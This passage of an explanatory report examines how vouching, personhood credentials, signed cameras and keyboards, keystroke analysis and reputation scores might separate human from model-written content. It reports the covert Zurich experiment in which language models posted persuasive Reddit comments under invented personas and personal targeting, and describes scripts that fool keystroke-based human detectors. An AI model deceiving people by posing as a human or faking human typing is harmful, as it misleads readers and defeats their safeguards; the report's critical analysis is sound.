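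Nostr's posts are spread more evenly, but its apps still depend on services for full rankings. The service advertised in Maximum Sats' *Add Spam Filtering to Your Nostr Client in 10 Lines* (2026) recrawls the network every six hours so that app developers don't have to. The operator also lets developers compare several services, and treats agreement between them as stronger evidence than any single score. That holds only if the services are independent, because two that read the same relays and use the same formula will make the same mistakes.

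Still, a Nostr app can drop a service that gets its scores wrong. Someone with an undeserved Farcaster label has fewer options. pichi advises finding a friend on the network who will stake their own reputation and appeal to the Warpcast team, because the team won't see messages from a labelled account.

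## What happened when open-source projects required newcomers to be vouched for?

An open-source software project can't set aside a stranger's code as easily as a social feed can put a stranger's post at the bottom, because somebody has to read the code before the project can use it.

Anyone may copy and change an open-source program. To get a change into the official version, an outsider sends a pull request, which is a proposed edit. The project's maintainers check that it works and suits the project, may ask for revisions, and then merge or close it. Outsiders who keep sending good requests learn how the project works, and some become maintainers.

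A language model can now write a plausible pull request in seconds, but a person still needs about as long as before to review one. Developers merged about 25 million pull requests a month on the code-hosting site GitHub in January 2023 and more than 90 million by mid-2026, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. Many reviewers are volunteers. In January 2026, cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after AI-generated reports had cut the valid share from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty, according to *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026).

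### How Vouch works

Mitchell Hashimoto, who maintains the terminal program Ghostty, said in SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source* that he used to get perhaps one bad pull request every six months. After AI tools spread, he said, it felt like one every other week. He first required contributors to disclose their use of AI. In February 2026 he released Vouch, which lets a project refuse code from anyone its maintainers haven't approved.

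The project keeps a plain text file with one username per line. The line "github:ines" would vouch for Ines's GitHub account, and "-github:viktor" would denounce Viktor's. Suppose Ines fixes a bug in her blogging software by changing three lines. When she opens a pull request, Vouch doesn't find her in the file and can close the request automatically. She then describes the bug in an issue, a message on the project's public list of problems. A maintainer replies "vouch", and the software adds her to the file. She reopens the request, and she won't need approval for the next one.

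Only people with an official role in the project can normally vouch, so Ines can't bring in Ravi. Within one project, Vouch is therefore a list of approved people rather than a trust graph. A graph forms only if projects read one another's lists. The software lets a project accept everyone another project has vouched for and reject everyone that project has denounced. Because each project chooses whose lists to read, it acts as its own seed, which keeps out fake projects.

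Vouch lists the names of platform accounts and doesn't use key pairs. This makes it easy to adopt, since contributors already have GitHub accounts and GitHub checks their logins. But contributors lose their vouch if GitHub closes their account, and anyone who steals the account gets the vouch too. The file format can name accounts on other sites, but it doesn't prove that "ines" on one site is the same person as "ines" on another.

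Tangled, a code-hosting site built on the AT Protocol, added vouching in spring 2026. Its accounts have DIDs, so a vouch can survive a change of host or key. In oppi.li's *2026-18* (2026), a Tangled developer writes that vouches already help to pick out trustworthy requests, but gives no figures. A week later, according to oppi.li's *2026-19* (2026), the site began attaching to each vouch or denunciation the pull request that prompted it, so that others could judge the evidence. By contrast, a GitHub maintainer reading another project's Vouch file sees a name and at most a short reason.

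### Adoption since February 2026

Vouch drew developers' attention quickly, gaining 3,024 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, within eleven days of its creation (Ecosyste.ms, *Vouch*, 2026). Trigger.dev, a platform for running background tasks, was requiring vouches by 11 February. The rule was so far down its instructions that matt-aitken (2026) moved it to the top in *Move vouch requirement to top of CONTRIBUTING.md*.

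Use seems to have lagged behind interest. Soon after Vouch launched, a developer built an index that searched GitHub for Vouch files and gave each person a combined score, with more weight for vouches from projects with many stars. In the discussion of rosslazer's *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, a commenter pointed out that anyone could create projects, farm stars for them and vouch for themselves. The commenter also expected the score to draw contributors away from small projects, and suggested something closer to PageRank. rosslazer agreed, but said there was "so little adoption" that the simplest method would do for now.

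In September 2026, *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (Robles and German, 2026) described five projects whose maintainers use AI agents themselves but restrict code from outsiders. Of the five, Ghostty was the only one with a vouching rule, which was still in force. Ladybird, a web browser, no longer accepts public pull requests, and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, accepts them only by invitation.

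Nobody seems to have published a before-and-after measurement of Vouch, which Hashimoto calls experimental. Evidence on its likely effects comes from studies of the requests it is meant to stop.

### One bad request per author

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for pull requests with terms such as "slop" or "ai spam" in the title or label, which maintainers often add when they reject a request. After removing 173 false matches by hand, they had 1,786 requests from 76 projects, the earliest from July 2024. Maintainers flagged 62 of the requests opened in January 2026 and 335 of those opened in July 2026.

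The maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 flagged requests, or 0.6%. That rate is weak evidence about AI-written code in general, because flagging a request is already close to rejecting it. The median flagged request changed two files, the same as in a large sample collected before AI coding tools, of which maintainers merged about 85%. A filter for unusually large changes would have missed most of the flagged requests.

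The 1,786 requests came from 1,074 accounts, and the median account sent one. In one of its two modes, Vouch blocks only denounced users, so it works as a blacklist. Even if all 76 projects had shared one blacklist and denounced every author immediately after the first flagged request, they would still have received 1,074 of the requests. The blacklist would have stopped at most the other 712, or 40%. A denounced author can also get around the block by opening a new account.

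This calculation may slightly underestimate how well blacklists work, because some maintainers had already banned offenders, which would make repeat offences look rarer. One account sent 52 flagged requests, but a blacklist can't do much about someone who tries once and leaves.

A whitelist, Vouch's stricter mode, stops first offences because it turns away everyone the maintainers don't know, including good contributors. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an older study by Pinto and colleagues, which found that casual contributors made up 49% of contributors to popular GitHub projects but made only 1.7% of the changes. By that measure, a project with a strict whitelist loses very little code in the short run, but the whitelist affects about half the people who would have helped.

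Raskin and colleagues treat their count as a lower bound, because many maintainers close bad requests without calling them slop. Part of the rise may come from more maintainers using the word. Two projects, Hugging Face's Transformers and the Python library Click, supply about 42% of the requests, so the totals partly reflect how those two teams work. Each flag is a maintainer's opinion, and some flagged requests may have been clumsy work by human beginners. In 117 cases, the only reason a maintainer gave was that the request looked AI-generated. Only 4.1% of authors protested, which is mildly reassuring, but the median unmerged request closed in about six hours, and discouraged beginners may have left without objecting.

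### The fall in newcomers' merge rates

Afroz and colleagues measured what happened to newcomers as a group. They collected 1.2 million pull requests made to 294 popular projects between January 2023 and December 2025, excluding accounts marked as bots. They used a statistical model to estimate the usual weekly level and variation from the first two years and project them into 2025. The projection represents 2025 without a surge in AI-assisted contributions, and the estimated effect is the difference between the real figures and the projection.

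| Contributors | Weekly requests compared with projection | Share merged compared with projection |
|---|---|---|
| One-time | +25 (+5.8%) | −18.2% |
| Recurring | +497 (+6.9%) | −3.5% |
| All | +520 (+6.8%) | −1.1% |

One-time contributors are people who sent exactly one request or issue to a project. The 18% drop in their merge rate is relative to the projection. Maintainers merged roughly 40% of their requests instead of the projected rate of about half, a difference of 9 percentage points.

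The table also shows that recurring contributors sent about 95% of the additional requests. The published figures imply that one-time contributors sent only about one request in twenty, so a vouching rule that turned all of them away would hardly have shortened the review queue. However, the sample leans towards large projects. Elastic's Kibana alone received about 28,000 requests in 2025, presumably many of them from the company's own staff. Strangers probably make up much more of the load in a small volunteer project.

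It is uncertain how much of the drop comes from AI. Afroz and colleagues couldn't see which pull requests used AI, and without a comparison group they can't rule out the effects of other changes in 2025. To test their method, they applied it as if the change had happened in January 2024. This test showed no false effect on the overall number of pull requests or the overall merge rate, but it did show false effects for issues, so the results for issues are weaker. They report no separate test for one-time contributors. The merge rates are also hard to reconcile, because the overall rate fell less than the rate in either group, even though the groups' proportions barely changed. The direction of the newcomer result seems more reliable than its size.

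Even if the figure is exact, it could mean that strangers sent worse code or that maintainers became quicker to reject them. Both probably happened. A maintainer who has closed ten worthless requests from new accounts will judge the eleventh more harshly, even if it comes from a good newcomer.

### Checking the request instead of the person

Rahman and colleagues asked 239 software practitioners in 31 countries how they judge AI-written requests. Few rejected them on principle. Respondents wanted a limited change with a clear reason, evidence that it worked beyond passing the automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. For newcomers, they gave more weight to visible participation in the current review than to the reputation on a profile.

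These are stated preferences, and busy maintainers don't always act on them. In Raskin and colleagues' data, maintainers cited the author's profile in 82 cases, and on Transformers a bot flagged accounts for being new or for copying many projects within a day. Judging people by their conduct in a review is also difficult in practice, because the maintainer has to start the review to see it. Vouching is an attempt to make that judgement earlier and with less effort, from a short exchange in an issue.

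A vouch covers every later request from the same person. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) notes that a known contributor may submit heavily AI-assisted code, while a new one may have checked an agent's work by hand. Reputation can't replace evidence about the particular change. It also can't expose a patient attacker like the one who took over xz.

Most projects with AI rules regulate the pull request itself. Rahman and colleagues report that Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI assistance, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure.

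- **Disclosure** costs an honest contributor one sentence. The Linux kernel, for example, asks for an "Assisted-by" tag. But among the requests in the Raskin dataset, authors disclosed AI use at the outset in only 13.9% of cases, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked.
- **Proof of testing** gives the maintainer something to check. Refined GitHub, a browser extension, has a bot that closes requests without it and invites human authors to add a screenshot or video. Models can fake this too, and mentors told one another on a mailing list about AI-generated screenshots of an interface that didn't exist.
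- **Bans** on AI-written code, such as Click's, are simple to state. Enforcing them means guessing who wrote the code, with the same risk of accusing innocent people that forum moderators face.
- **Limits** on open requests came from GitHub in June 2026. GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) explains that a project can set a maximum for each outsider and exempt trusted contributors.

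A maintainer of AutoGPT, an AI agent project, told GitHub that the limits had made the team want to review pull requests again. This is weak evidence, because GitHub chose which testimonials to publish. A limit helps most against someone who opens ten requests at once, but does nothing about the median offender, who opens one. GitHub plans to automatically exempt people who have had a request merged in the project, belong to the right organisation or have an old enough account. Account age is the weakest of these criteria, for the same reason that waiting periods for new keys are weak.

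Afroz and colleagues asked 229 practitioners how likely they were to adopt each of eleven defences. Stricter automatic tests ranked highest, with 73% likely or very likely to adopt them. Only 39% said the same of verified identity or endorsement by trusted members, the second-lowest figure. That item combined two different measures, so it doesn't show how many would reject vouching alone.

### How newcomers earn trust

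The case for vouching rests on maintainers' right to decide how they spend their time. In July, a developer wrote on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) that they had been told they had a moral duty to review newcomers' code so that open source would have enough maintainers in future. The developer saw the value of this but refused. That seems fair, because an open-source licence lets people use and change the code but doesn't entitle them to a developer's time.

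The argument against vouching is that strangers used to earn trust by sending code. Robles and German argue that vouching makes insiders choose newcomers earlier, when they know less about them, and that people tend to choose others like themselves. Users who want a neglected feature can also no longer write it and offer it to the project, and can only ask for it. The damage would take years to appear, since a project with a few busy maintainers and good AI agents can look healthy until a maintainer quits.

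Popular open-source projects were already marking a smaller share of their issues as suitable for beginners before Vouch existed. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 popular projects, 30 of which label some issues this way. The share of issues with the label held steady for three years, then began to fall in January 2024. The data end in June 2025, so vouching can't have caused that decline.

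AI may also be making outside code less valuable. Robles and German think that a maintainer who understands a problem can now often direct an agent to fix it with less effort than it takes to review someone else's fix. If so, Ines's clear description of the bug matters more to the project than her three lines of code, and the project loses little under a rule that rejects her code but welcomes her report. Projects would then need another way to find their next maintainers, because describing bugs well doesn't show that someone can look after the code.

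Vouch can check issues as well as pull requests, and close those from unvouched people. If a project turns on both checks, a newcomer like Ines can't introduce herself there and would have to know a maintainer already. Leaving issues open gives her a way in, but models can just as easily fill the issue list with plausible reports.

A project could combine the tools by limiting strangers to one open request each and exempting people on the vouch list. Newcomers could then show what they can do, but maintainers would still have to look at each author's first bad request. These make up 60% of the total in the Raskin data.

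## Can a credential show that a person wrote the text?

A maintainer can vouch for Ines without knowing who or what will write her next pull request, and her signature on it won't show a reader who or what wrote it. Demand for evidence of authorship seems to be growing. The journalist Gretel Kahn (2026), in *Journalists will have to prove they're human*, predicts more interest in tools that authenticate what people read. Existing proposals offer evidence about the account holder, the device that captured the content, or the process of writing.

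### One credential per person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that lets people prove to a website that they are real people without revealing anything else. An issuer, such as a government, a charity or a company, checks that an applicant is a person and hasn't already received one of its credentials. It can use identity documents, a body measurement such as an iris scan, or vouches from people it already trusts. Vouches are good evidence that somebody exists but weaker evidence that they have applied only once, because a person can collect vouches from separate circles of friends.

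The proposal requires that each issuer give a person at most one credential, and that the credential produce a different pseudonym for each website. Websites can't use the credential to match a person's pseudonyms, and the issuer can't trace that person, even if the websites and the issuer pool their records.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers because a single one would have too much power over who can take part online. With five issuers, a spammer could collect five credentials, still far fewer than the thousand keys he can make in a morning.

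### Proving membership without giving a name

The issuer could keep a list of public keys, one for each credential holder. Ines then has to prove that she knows the private key for one of them without revealing which. She can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement being proved.

One method, which underlies some ring signatures, adapts the conversation behind the Schnorr signature. It uses the forger's trick of choosing R to fit a challenge known in advance. Suppose the list contains only Ines's public key, 13, and Ravi's, 16. As in the earlier signing example, g = 2, multiplication is modulo 23 and exponents are modulo 11. Ines's private key is 7, and she doesn't know Ravi's.

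1. Ines fakes the part for Ravi's key. She makes up a challenge of 3 and an answer of 9, then works out the R that fits them, which is 3.
2. For her own key, she picks a fresh random number, 5. This gives R = 2^5 = 32, which leaves 9.
3. She sends both values of R, and the website replies with a random challenge, 9.
4. The challenges for the two keys must add up to 9. She has already used 3 for Ravi's, so hers must be 6. She couldn't have predicted this, so she needs her private key to answer it: 5 + 6·7 = 47, which leaves 3.
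5. The website confirms that 6 + 3 = 9 and tests both answers. For Ines's key, 2^3 = 8, and 9·13^6 also leaves 8. For Ravi's, 2^9 leaves 6, and so does 3·16^3.

Both parts pass the same test, so the proof shows the website that Ines or Ravi took part but not which one. This kind of proof gets longer with every key on the list, so a system with millions of users would need more complex proofs that stay short.

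The website also has to notice if Ines signs up twice. Her software combines her secret with the website's name to calculate a string called a nullifier. The string is always the same for that website and different for any other, and nobody can work back from it to her credential. The proof must also show that she calculated the string correctly, or she could invent a new one. If a forum bans her, it keeps the string and refuses it in future. This gives her a name she can't replace, as Friedman and Resnick wanted, but only within that forum.

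The separate pseudonyms also stop her reputation from following her between websites, though that portability is the main attraction of a DID. A signed network could avoid this by asking her to attach a single proof to her DID, showing that its owner holds a credential not yet used on that network, so her posts would still build up a record under one name.

### World ID and government wallets in late 2026

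The best-known system of this type is World ID, from a company that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) describes a device called an Orb that photographs a person's irises and creates an encrypted record that the company says it can't read. The person can later prove who they are with a phone camera and an app that checks against that record. In October 2026 Zoom, Bain Capital and VanEck adopted the system, and verified people on a Zoom call can show a blue badge.

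The company had aimed to sign up a billion people. By April 2026, nearly 18 million had used an Orb, according to a Business Insider report relayed in InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома* (2026). The company laid off staff in June, and some countries have temporarily banned it or investigated its handling of data. The foundation behind the project then raised $52 million to expand, as Dina (2026) reports in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*. People in more than 150 countries can now download the app, but they still have to visit an Orb to prove they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*.

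The European Union is taking a different approach, with a phone app that holds signed digital copies of official documents. Each member country was due to offer one by 24 December 2026, but only three of the 27 had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). A Latvian official said in early December that practically no country would meet the deadline, and expects a launch in the first half of 2027 (Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027*).

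These wallets don't automatically meet the privacy standard that Adler and colleagues set. In the planned design, described in *Credential Disclosure in (EU) Digital Identity Wallets* (Zingg, Kostiainen and colleagues, 2026), the issuer hashes each fact about the holder separately and signs the result, so Ines can show that she is over 18 without showing her address. But if she shows the same signature to two websites, they can compare it and tell she is the same visitor. To prevent this, a wallet needs a supply of single-use credentials or a zero-knowledge proof. Digital rights groups have warned that the safeguards aren't ready and that the wallets could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026).

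### What a verified person can still do

Suppose a forum allows one account per credential. Viktor could once open a thousand accounts for almost nothing, but now he needs a thousand people to verify accounts and hand them over. If each charges $10, he pays $10,000, plus $10 to replace each banned account.

Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if a service lets people use one credential without limit, much as workers now solve CAPTCHAs for bots. A limit of one account per service makes farming more expensive but doesn't end it. Someone who never visits a forum loses nothing by selling their account there, and because their pseudonyms on different services can't be linked, a ban from the forum doesn't affect them anywhere else. Issuers can make credentials expire quickly or ask holders to prove regularly that they still have them. That makes it harder to sell a credential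 outright, but a person can still pass each check and then give the account back to a program.

The credential doesn't show who or what wrote the text. Ines could prove that she is a person and then post chatbot-written articles all day. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could spread misleading AI-generated posts from a single verified account. They argue that such posts would spread less widely without fake accounts to amplify them. That is plausible for propaganda, but it is little help to a reader whose search results are full of dull articles.

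Some people will deliberately let programs run their verified accounts. Adler and colleagues list as a benefit that people could use their credentials to vouch for AI agents, and Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World is building tools for this. A valid credential on such an account shows that some person vouches for the program. That may satisfy Tom, since it gives him somebody to block permanently.

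Adler and colleagues based their case on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break strong cryptography. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 make the second assumption less certain. Many of the shortest zero-knowledge proofs rely on elliptic curves, which those weaknesses may affect. Proofs that rely only on hashes are much longer.

### Cameras that sign photographs

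Photographs offer more direct evidence, because a sensor records them. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching a signed record, called a manifest, to an image, video or sound file. The manifest contains a hash of the content and describes how it was made and edited. *On-Device Watermarking* (Kherraz, 2025) compares the system to the one for secure websites. Certificate authorities vet the signers, and a reader's software checks each signature against a list of authorities it trusts.

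The signer of a C2PA manifest is usually the maker of the camera or editing program, or a publisher, so the manifest can show which model of camera took a picture without naming the photographer. Trust over IP's *How Can We Trust What We See Online?* (2025) explains that C2PA covers how a work was made, while a separate group is developing ways for creators to add their identity.

Kherraz argues that a chip beside the sensor should sign each image to show that a physical device captured it. Canon and Apple are among the first companies to support this kind of signing, according to *Towards Proof of Authorship*, an essay by Evan Czaplicki, the creator of the programming language Elm.

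Signing inside the camera doesn't guarantee that the camera captured the image it signs. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a photographer showed that the multiple-exposure mode could put a valid signature on an image from elsewhere. Revoking a certificate also casts doubt on genuine pictures that relied on it. A forger could get a valid signature without a software fault by photographing a generated image on a good screen, because the camera did take that photograph.

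Editing causes another problem because it breaks a photograph's original signature, and almost every published photograph has been cropped or brightened. The editing program therefore adds a manifest of its own, but Kherraz points out that the last "edit" could replace the whole picture with a generated one. To detect this, readers would have to compare the published version with the original, and he suggests that browsers could let them do this with a double tap.

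### Keyboards that sign keystrokes

Kherraz leaves text out of his proposal because text has no sensor. Czaplicki wants the keyboard to serve as the sensor. A chip in the keyboard would sign each sequence of key presses, and software could then check that those presses produce a given document. He also wants programming languages that track where each part of a document came from, so that an essay could record which paragraphs came from which author's keyboard and which came from a model. Eventually, computers that enforce these rules could form their own network. Czaplicki expects that people who run influence operations with bots "will at least have to get some keyboards involved".

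But Ines could ask a chatbot for an article on bottom brackets and retype it from another screen. Every key press would be real and every signature valid. Condrey (2026) estimates in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* that retyping a 500-word essay takes about ten minutes. At that rate, a thousand posts would take Viktor about 167 hours. That would discourage bulk spam unless he built a machine to press the keys, but ten minutes would hardly deter a student with one essay to hand in.

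By Spence's standard, signed typing is also a poor signal of quality, because it takes more effort from the honest author than from the cheat. An honest author who spends an afternoon thinking and typing gets the same proof as a cheat who spends ten minutes copying.

### Records of how a text was written

Some researchers have also tried to use typing rhythm as evidence that a person wrote the text. One measure divides the standard deviation of the gaps between key presses by their average. A simple script that leaves gaps of 50, 60 and 70 milliseconds scores 0.14. A person who leaves gaps of 80, 100 and 120 milliseconds and then stops for 900 to think scores 1.16.

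Condrey, whose company builds keystroke-analysis software, tested this idea on 13,000 typing sessions from 1,060 people. With a cut-off of about 0.27, the measure perfectly separated people from simple scripts, but it couldn't separate writing from copying. In another dataset, 34 people retyped essays by a language model, and all of them passed. Their average score was 0.99, about the same as in the 13,000 sessions. Condrey calculates that even the best possible test using this measure would confuse composing with copying about 47% of the time, which is close to guessing. An earlier experiment with set phrases found a larger difference between the two, but an ideal test would still have been wrong in about a quarter of cases.

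If the recording software trusts the computer it runs on, a program can fake the typing. Condrey wrote programs that imitate human typing rhythms, and each of five trained classifiers accepted at least 99.8% of their sessions as human. Even when the cut-off was raised high enough to reject a third of real people, 44% of the best imitations passed. A signing keyboard would block this kind of software forgery, but it wouldn't stop a person from retyping text they didn't write. Condrey says the technology detects bots but not ghostwriters.

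A record of the drafts contains more evidence than the timing alone. Writers delete half a clause, rephrase it and go back to insert a word three sentences earlier, while people copying a text mostly type it straight through and correct their typos. A cheat who knows this can add false starts, and a model could presumably script them. An examiner could also interrupt a student to ask why they chose an example. The answers are harder to fake, but the questions disrupt the writing and would make little sense for a blog post.

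In *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026), Condrey combines several of these records. Every 30 seconds, the writer's computer commits to a hash of the document, typing measurements, and the result of a calculation that takes a minimum amount of time even on a fast machine. The time requirement is meant to stop anyone from faking an hour's work in a minute. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the measurements fall within the normal human range and that the text grew through gradual editing, without revealing the measurements or the drafts. Proofs for a one-hour session took 23 seconds to make on a recent Apple computer, and a website can check one in about 8 milliseconds.

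The proof shows that suitable measurements exist, but not that a keyboard produced them, since the author controls the computer that records them. Condrey designed the system with dishonest authors in mind, and puts the chance of a forged session passing at less than one in a trillion with some extra checks added. That estimate comes from calculations and simulations, and tests with live writers are still to come. The other paper's results are a reason to wait for those tests, because its imitations passed by resembling human typing rather than by luck. Even if the system works, it certifies only that some person wrote the text. Ines would need to add an ordinary signature to show that it was her.

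### What people give up to prove they are human

Typing data can reveal more than authorship. Condrey cites research that links variation in typing rhythm to early Parkinson's disease, and a study that identified emotional states with 77–88% accuracy. Typing rhythm can also identify the same person across different documents. A hidden record is therefore much safer than one that a company stores, and an author who writes about her illness under a separate name has good reason not to make any record. Cameras can also expose their users. If each camera has its own key, anyone can collect the pictures it has taken and try to identify the photographer, which could endanger journalists. Kherraz suggests giving each camera a set of keys to choose from at random.

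Wallets can protect people's privacy only if people refuse unnecessary requests. In a browsing simulation, Zingg and colleagues showed 1,002 people requests for official credentials from named websites. About 20% agreed to give news sites their official ID, and about 31% agreed to share medical records with LinkedIn, although almost nobody in a separate survey said they would. When the researchers added an assistant that showed expert recommendations, the share of mistaken decisions fell from about 15% to 7%. Nobody handed over a real document, and most of the requests came without a stated reason, so people may be more careful in practice. Still, if blogs and forums start asking visitors to prove they are human, many will probably hand over their names as well.

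Ide and Sharma (2025), in *Personhood Credentials*, interviewed 23 people and found them wary of the unknown risks of a new system. Their willingness to use it depended on what data it required, who issued the credential and what it was for. Some suggested regular biometric checks to ensure that only the rightful owner used a credential. These checks would make it harder to lend a credential, but each one would be another chance to collect sensitive data. The sample is too small to show how common these views are.

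Some people couldn't get a credential. Adler and colleagues note that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and that a hostile government could deny credentials to its critics. Keystroke records also wouldn't work for writers who dictate, or who use AI because of a disability. Adler and colleagues describe a man who lost his voice and now speaks through an AI voice, which leads phone systems to wrongly flag him as a scammer.

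For ranking posts, a credential would help most with newcomers. Tom's app gives Ines's new key a score of zero because a spammer could make a thousand like it. If she could show that her key is the only one its owner has verified on the network, the app could safely show a few of her posts to strangers and use their reactions to rank her after that. Viktor would have to buy another person's verification for every extra key. An app could accept a credential, a follow or a vouch, so people without credentials would be no worse off than now.

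## Can reputation alone separate model-written text from poor human writing?

A personhood credential might help Ines's new key attract its first readers. After that, the key's reputation depends on how people respond to her posts. A reputation score estimates how much readers will value a key's next post, not who wrote it. Readers' responses are evidence of authorship only if models write better or worse than people do, so a reputation filter removes model-written text only to the extent that it is worse.

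### A thousand posts through a filter

Suppose language models wrote 400 of 1,000 incoming posts. A quarter of the model-written posts are good, as are half of the human-written ones. Tom's app uses reputation to decide which posts to show, and it passes 90% of the good posts and only 10% of the poor ones.

| Written by | Good, arriving | Poor, arriving | Good, shown | Poor, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
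| Models | 100 | 300 | 90 | 30 |
| People | 300 | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 360 | 60 |

Tom sees 420 posts, of which 360 are good, so the share of good posts rises from 40% to 86%. The model-written share falls much less, from 40% to 29%. People wrote 300 of the 580 posts the app hides, so a low ranking is poor evidence that a model wrote a post.

The filter passes a fraction 0.1 + 0.8q of a group's posts, where q is the share that are good. That fraction is 0.3 for models and 0.5 for people, so filtering 400 model-written posts and 600 human ones leaves 120 and 300. If both groups write equally well, the filter passes the same fraction of each group's posts, and the mix doesn't change however good the filter is. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes at a time.

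| Change | Good share of what Tom sees | Model-written share of what Tom sees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 29% |
| The filter makes no mistakes | 100% | 25% |
| Half of model-written posts are good | 90% | 40% |
| Three-quarters of model-written posts are good | 93% | 48% |
| Models write ten times as many posts | 78% | 80% |

Even if a filter removed every poor post, 25% of the remaining posts would be model-written, because models wrote 100 of the 400 good posts. In the last row, models wrote 87% of the posts that arrived, and the number of poor posts that reach Tom rises from 60 to 330.

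### Likes on LinkedIn and upvotes on Reddit

Real readers don't seem to mark model-written posts down much. In their LinkedIn study, Wu and colleagues used an open detector to score 995,629 posts by 420,288 authors from 0 to 1 for AI involvement. Posts with higher scores drew a slightly stronger response than the same author's other posts, and ten visible features accounted for 92% of the difference. Length accounted for 60%, having fewer links for 34%, and requests for a response, such as a post promising the secret of making money on LinkedIn to anyone who commented "TRUST", for about 5%.

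A reputation score compares different authors, though, and the results across authors are mixed. Wu and colleagues' coefficients imply that authors whose average AI score is 0.1 higher get about 3.5% fewer reactions per post and about 13% more comments, after adjusting for follower counts where these were known. Ranking authors by reactions would therefore move heavier users of AI down a little, while ranking them by comments would move them up.

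The detector also makes mistakes. It labelled 6.6% of LinkedIn posts from before ChatGPT as AI-generated, and 23% of recent ones, so people may have written up to a quarter of the recent posts it labelled that way. Such errors usually make a real difference look smaller than it is.

Older Reddit data show a similar pattern. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, examined nine million long comments from 2022 to 2024 in 51 Reddit forums. They compared the scores of machine-written and human comments in 102 cases, each covering one forum in one month. There was no consistent difference in 76 cases, and the machine-written comments scored higher in 25 of the other 26.

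The study is dated, since it covers models only up to 2024, and its comparison didn't adjust for a comment's length or its author's popularity. The detector flagged text only at high confidence, so the study can't show how less obvious machine text scored. Seven of the 25 cases came from a forum for teenagers, where La Cava and colleagues found that machine text was repetitive and lacked punctuation. Quality doesn't easily explain why machine text scored higher there.

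### A covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran the closest thing to a direct test of whether a model can earn a reputation, though the experiment should not have taken place. They secretly used accounts to post comments written by language models on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and give an award called a delta to any comment that changes their mind.

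The researchers ran their Reddit experiment without the consent of the forum's users and broke its rule against undisclosed AI comments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* describes accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. For some comments, a model first guessed the other person's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their past posts. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the instructions to the models falsely claimed the users had consented. The researchers told the moderators only after they had finished collecting data. The university formally warned the project's leader, 404 Media reported that Reddit's chief legal officer called the study "deeply wrong", and the team decided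 not to publish.

The accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, or about one for every thirteen comments. *Can AI Change Your View?*, a draft summary, reported success rates of 9% to 18% depending on the method, against 3% for human commenters. Those rates exclude more than half of the discussions because the posts were later deleted. The accounts also earned more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's reputation score, and the team wrote that no user suggested the comments came from an AI.

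A forum that rewards good arguments gave a good reputation to models that are now about two years old. Reddit's own systems did better than its users. Ho (2025) reports that within two weeks Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their comments without telling the account holder. The other 13 remained active.

### Do votes measure quality?

Wu and colleagues warn that more engagement doesn't make a post better, and note that many platforms demote posts that beg for comments. Votes also depend a good deal on luck. Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger had a program pick 93,019 new Reddit posts and randomly give each an upvote, a downvote or no vote. Four days later, the upvoted posts scored 11% higher than those with no added vote, according to Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) describes another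 experiment, in which people who could see earlier ratings tended to reinforce them.

Blind ratings avoid some of these problems, because readers score a text without knowing who wrote it or what others thought. Wu and colleagues cite three such studies, on literary passages, poems and persuasive writing, and in all three readers rated the model's text above the human one. The newest is from 2025, so all three tested models at least a year older than today's. Short pieces judged on style are also an easy case for a model, and none of the studies tested whether practical advice, such as how to free a seized pedal, worked.

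People rate a text lower when they are told that a model wrote it. In another study that Wu and colleagues cite, readers were less willing to share news headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. A score collected from suspicious readers therefore reflects both the quality of a text and their guesses about who wrote it. Text that sounds like a chatbot would score lower even if a person wrote it, and model-written text that doesn't would not be penalised.

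On this evidence, the third row of the table, where models match people, is a more realistic guess for short social posts than the first row. There is too little evidence to choose a row for long, specialised or factual writing.

### A trusted key that starts posting unread output

The example assumed that a key's past posts are a good guide to its next one, which stops being true when the owner changes how she works.

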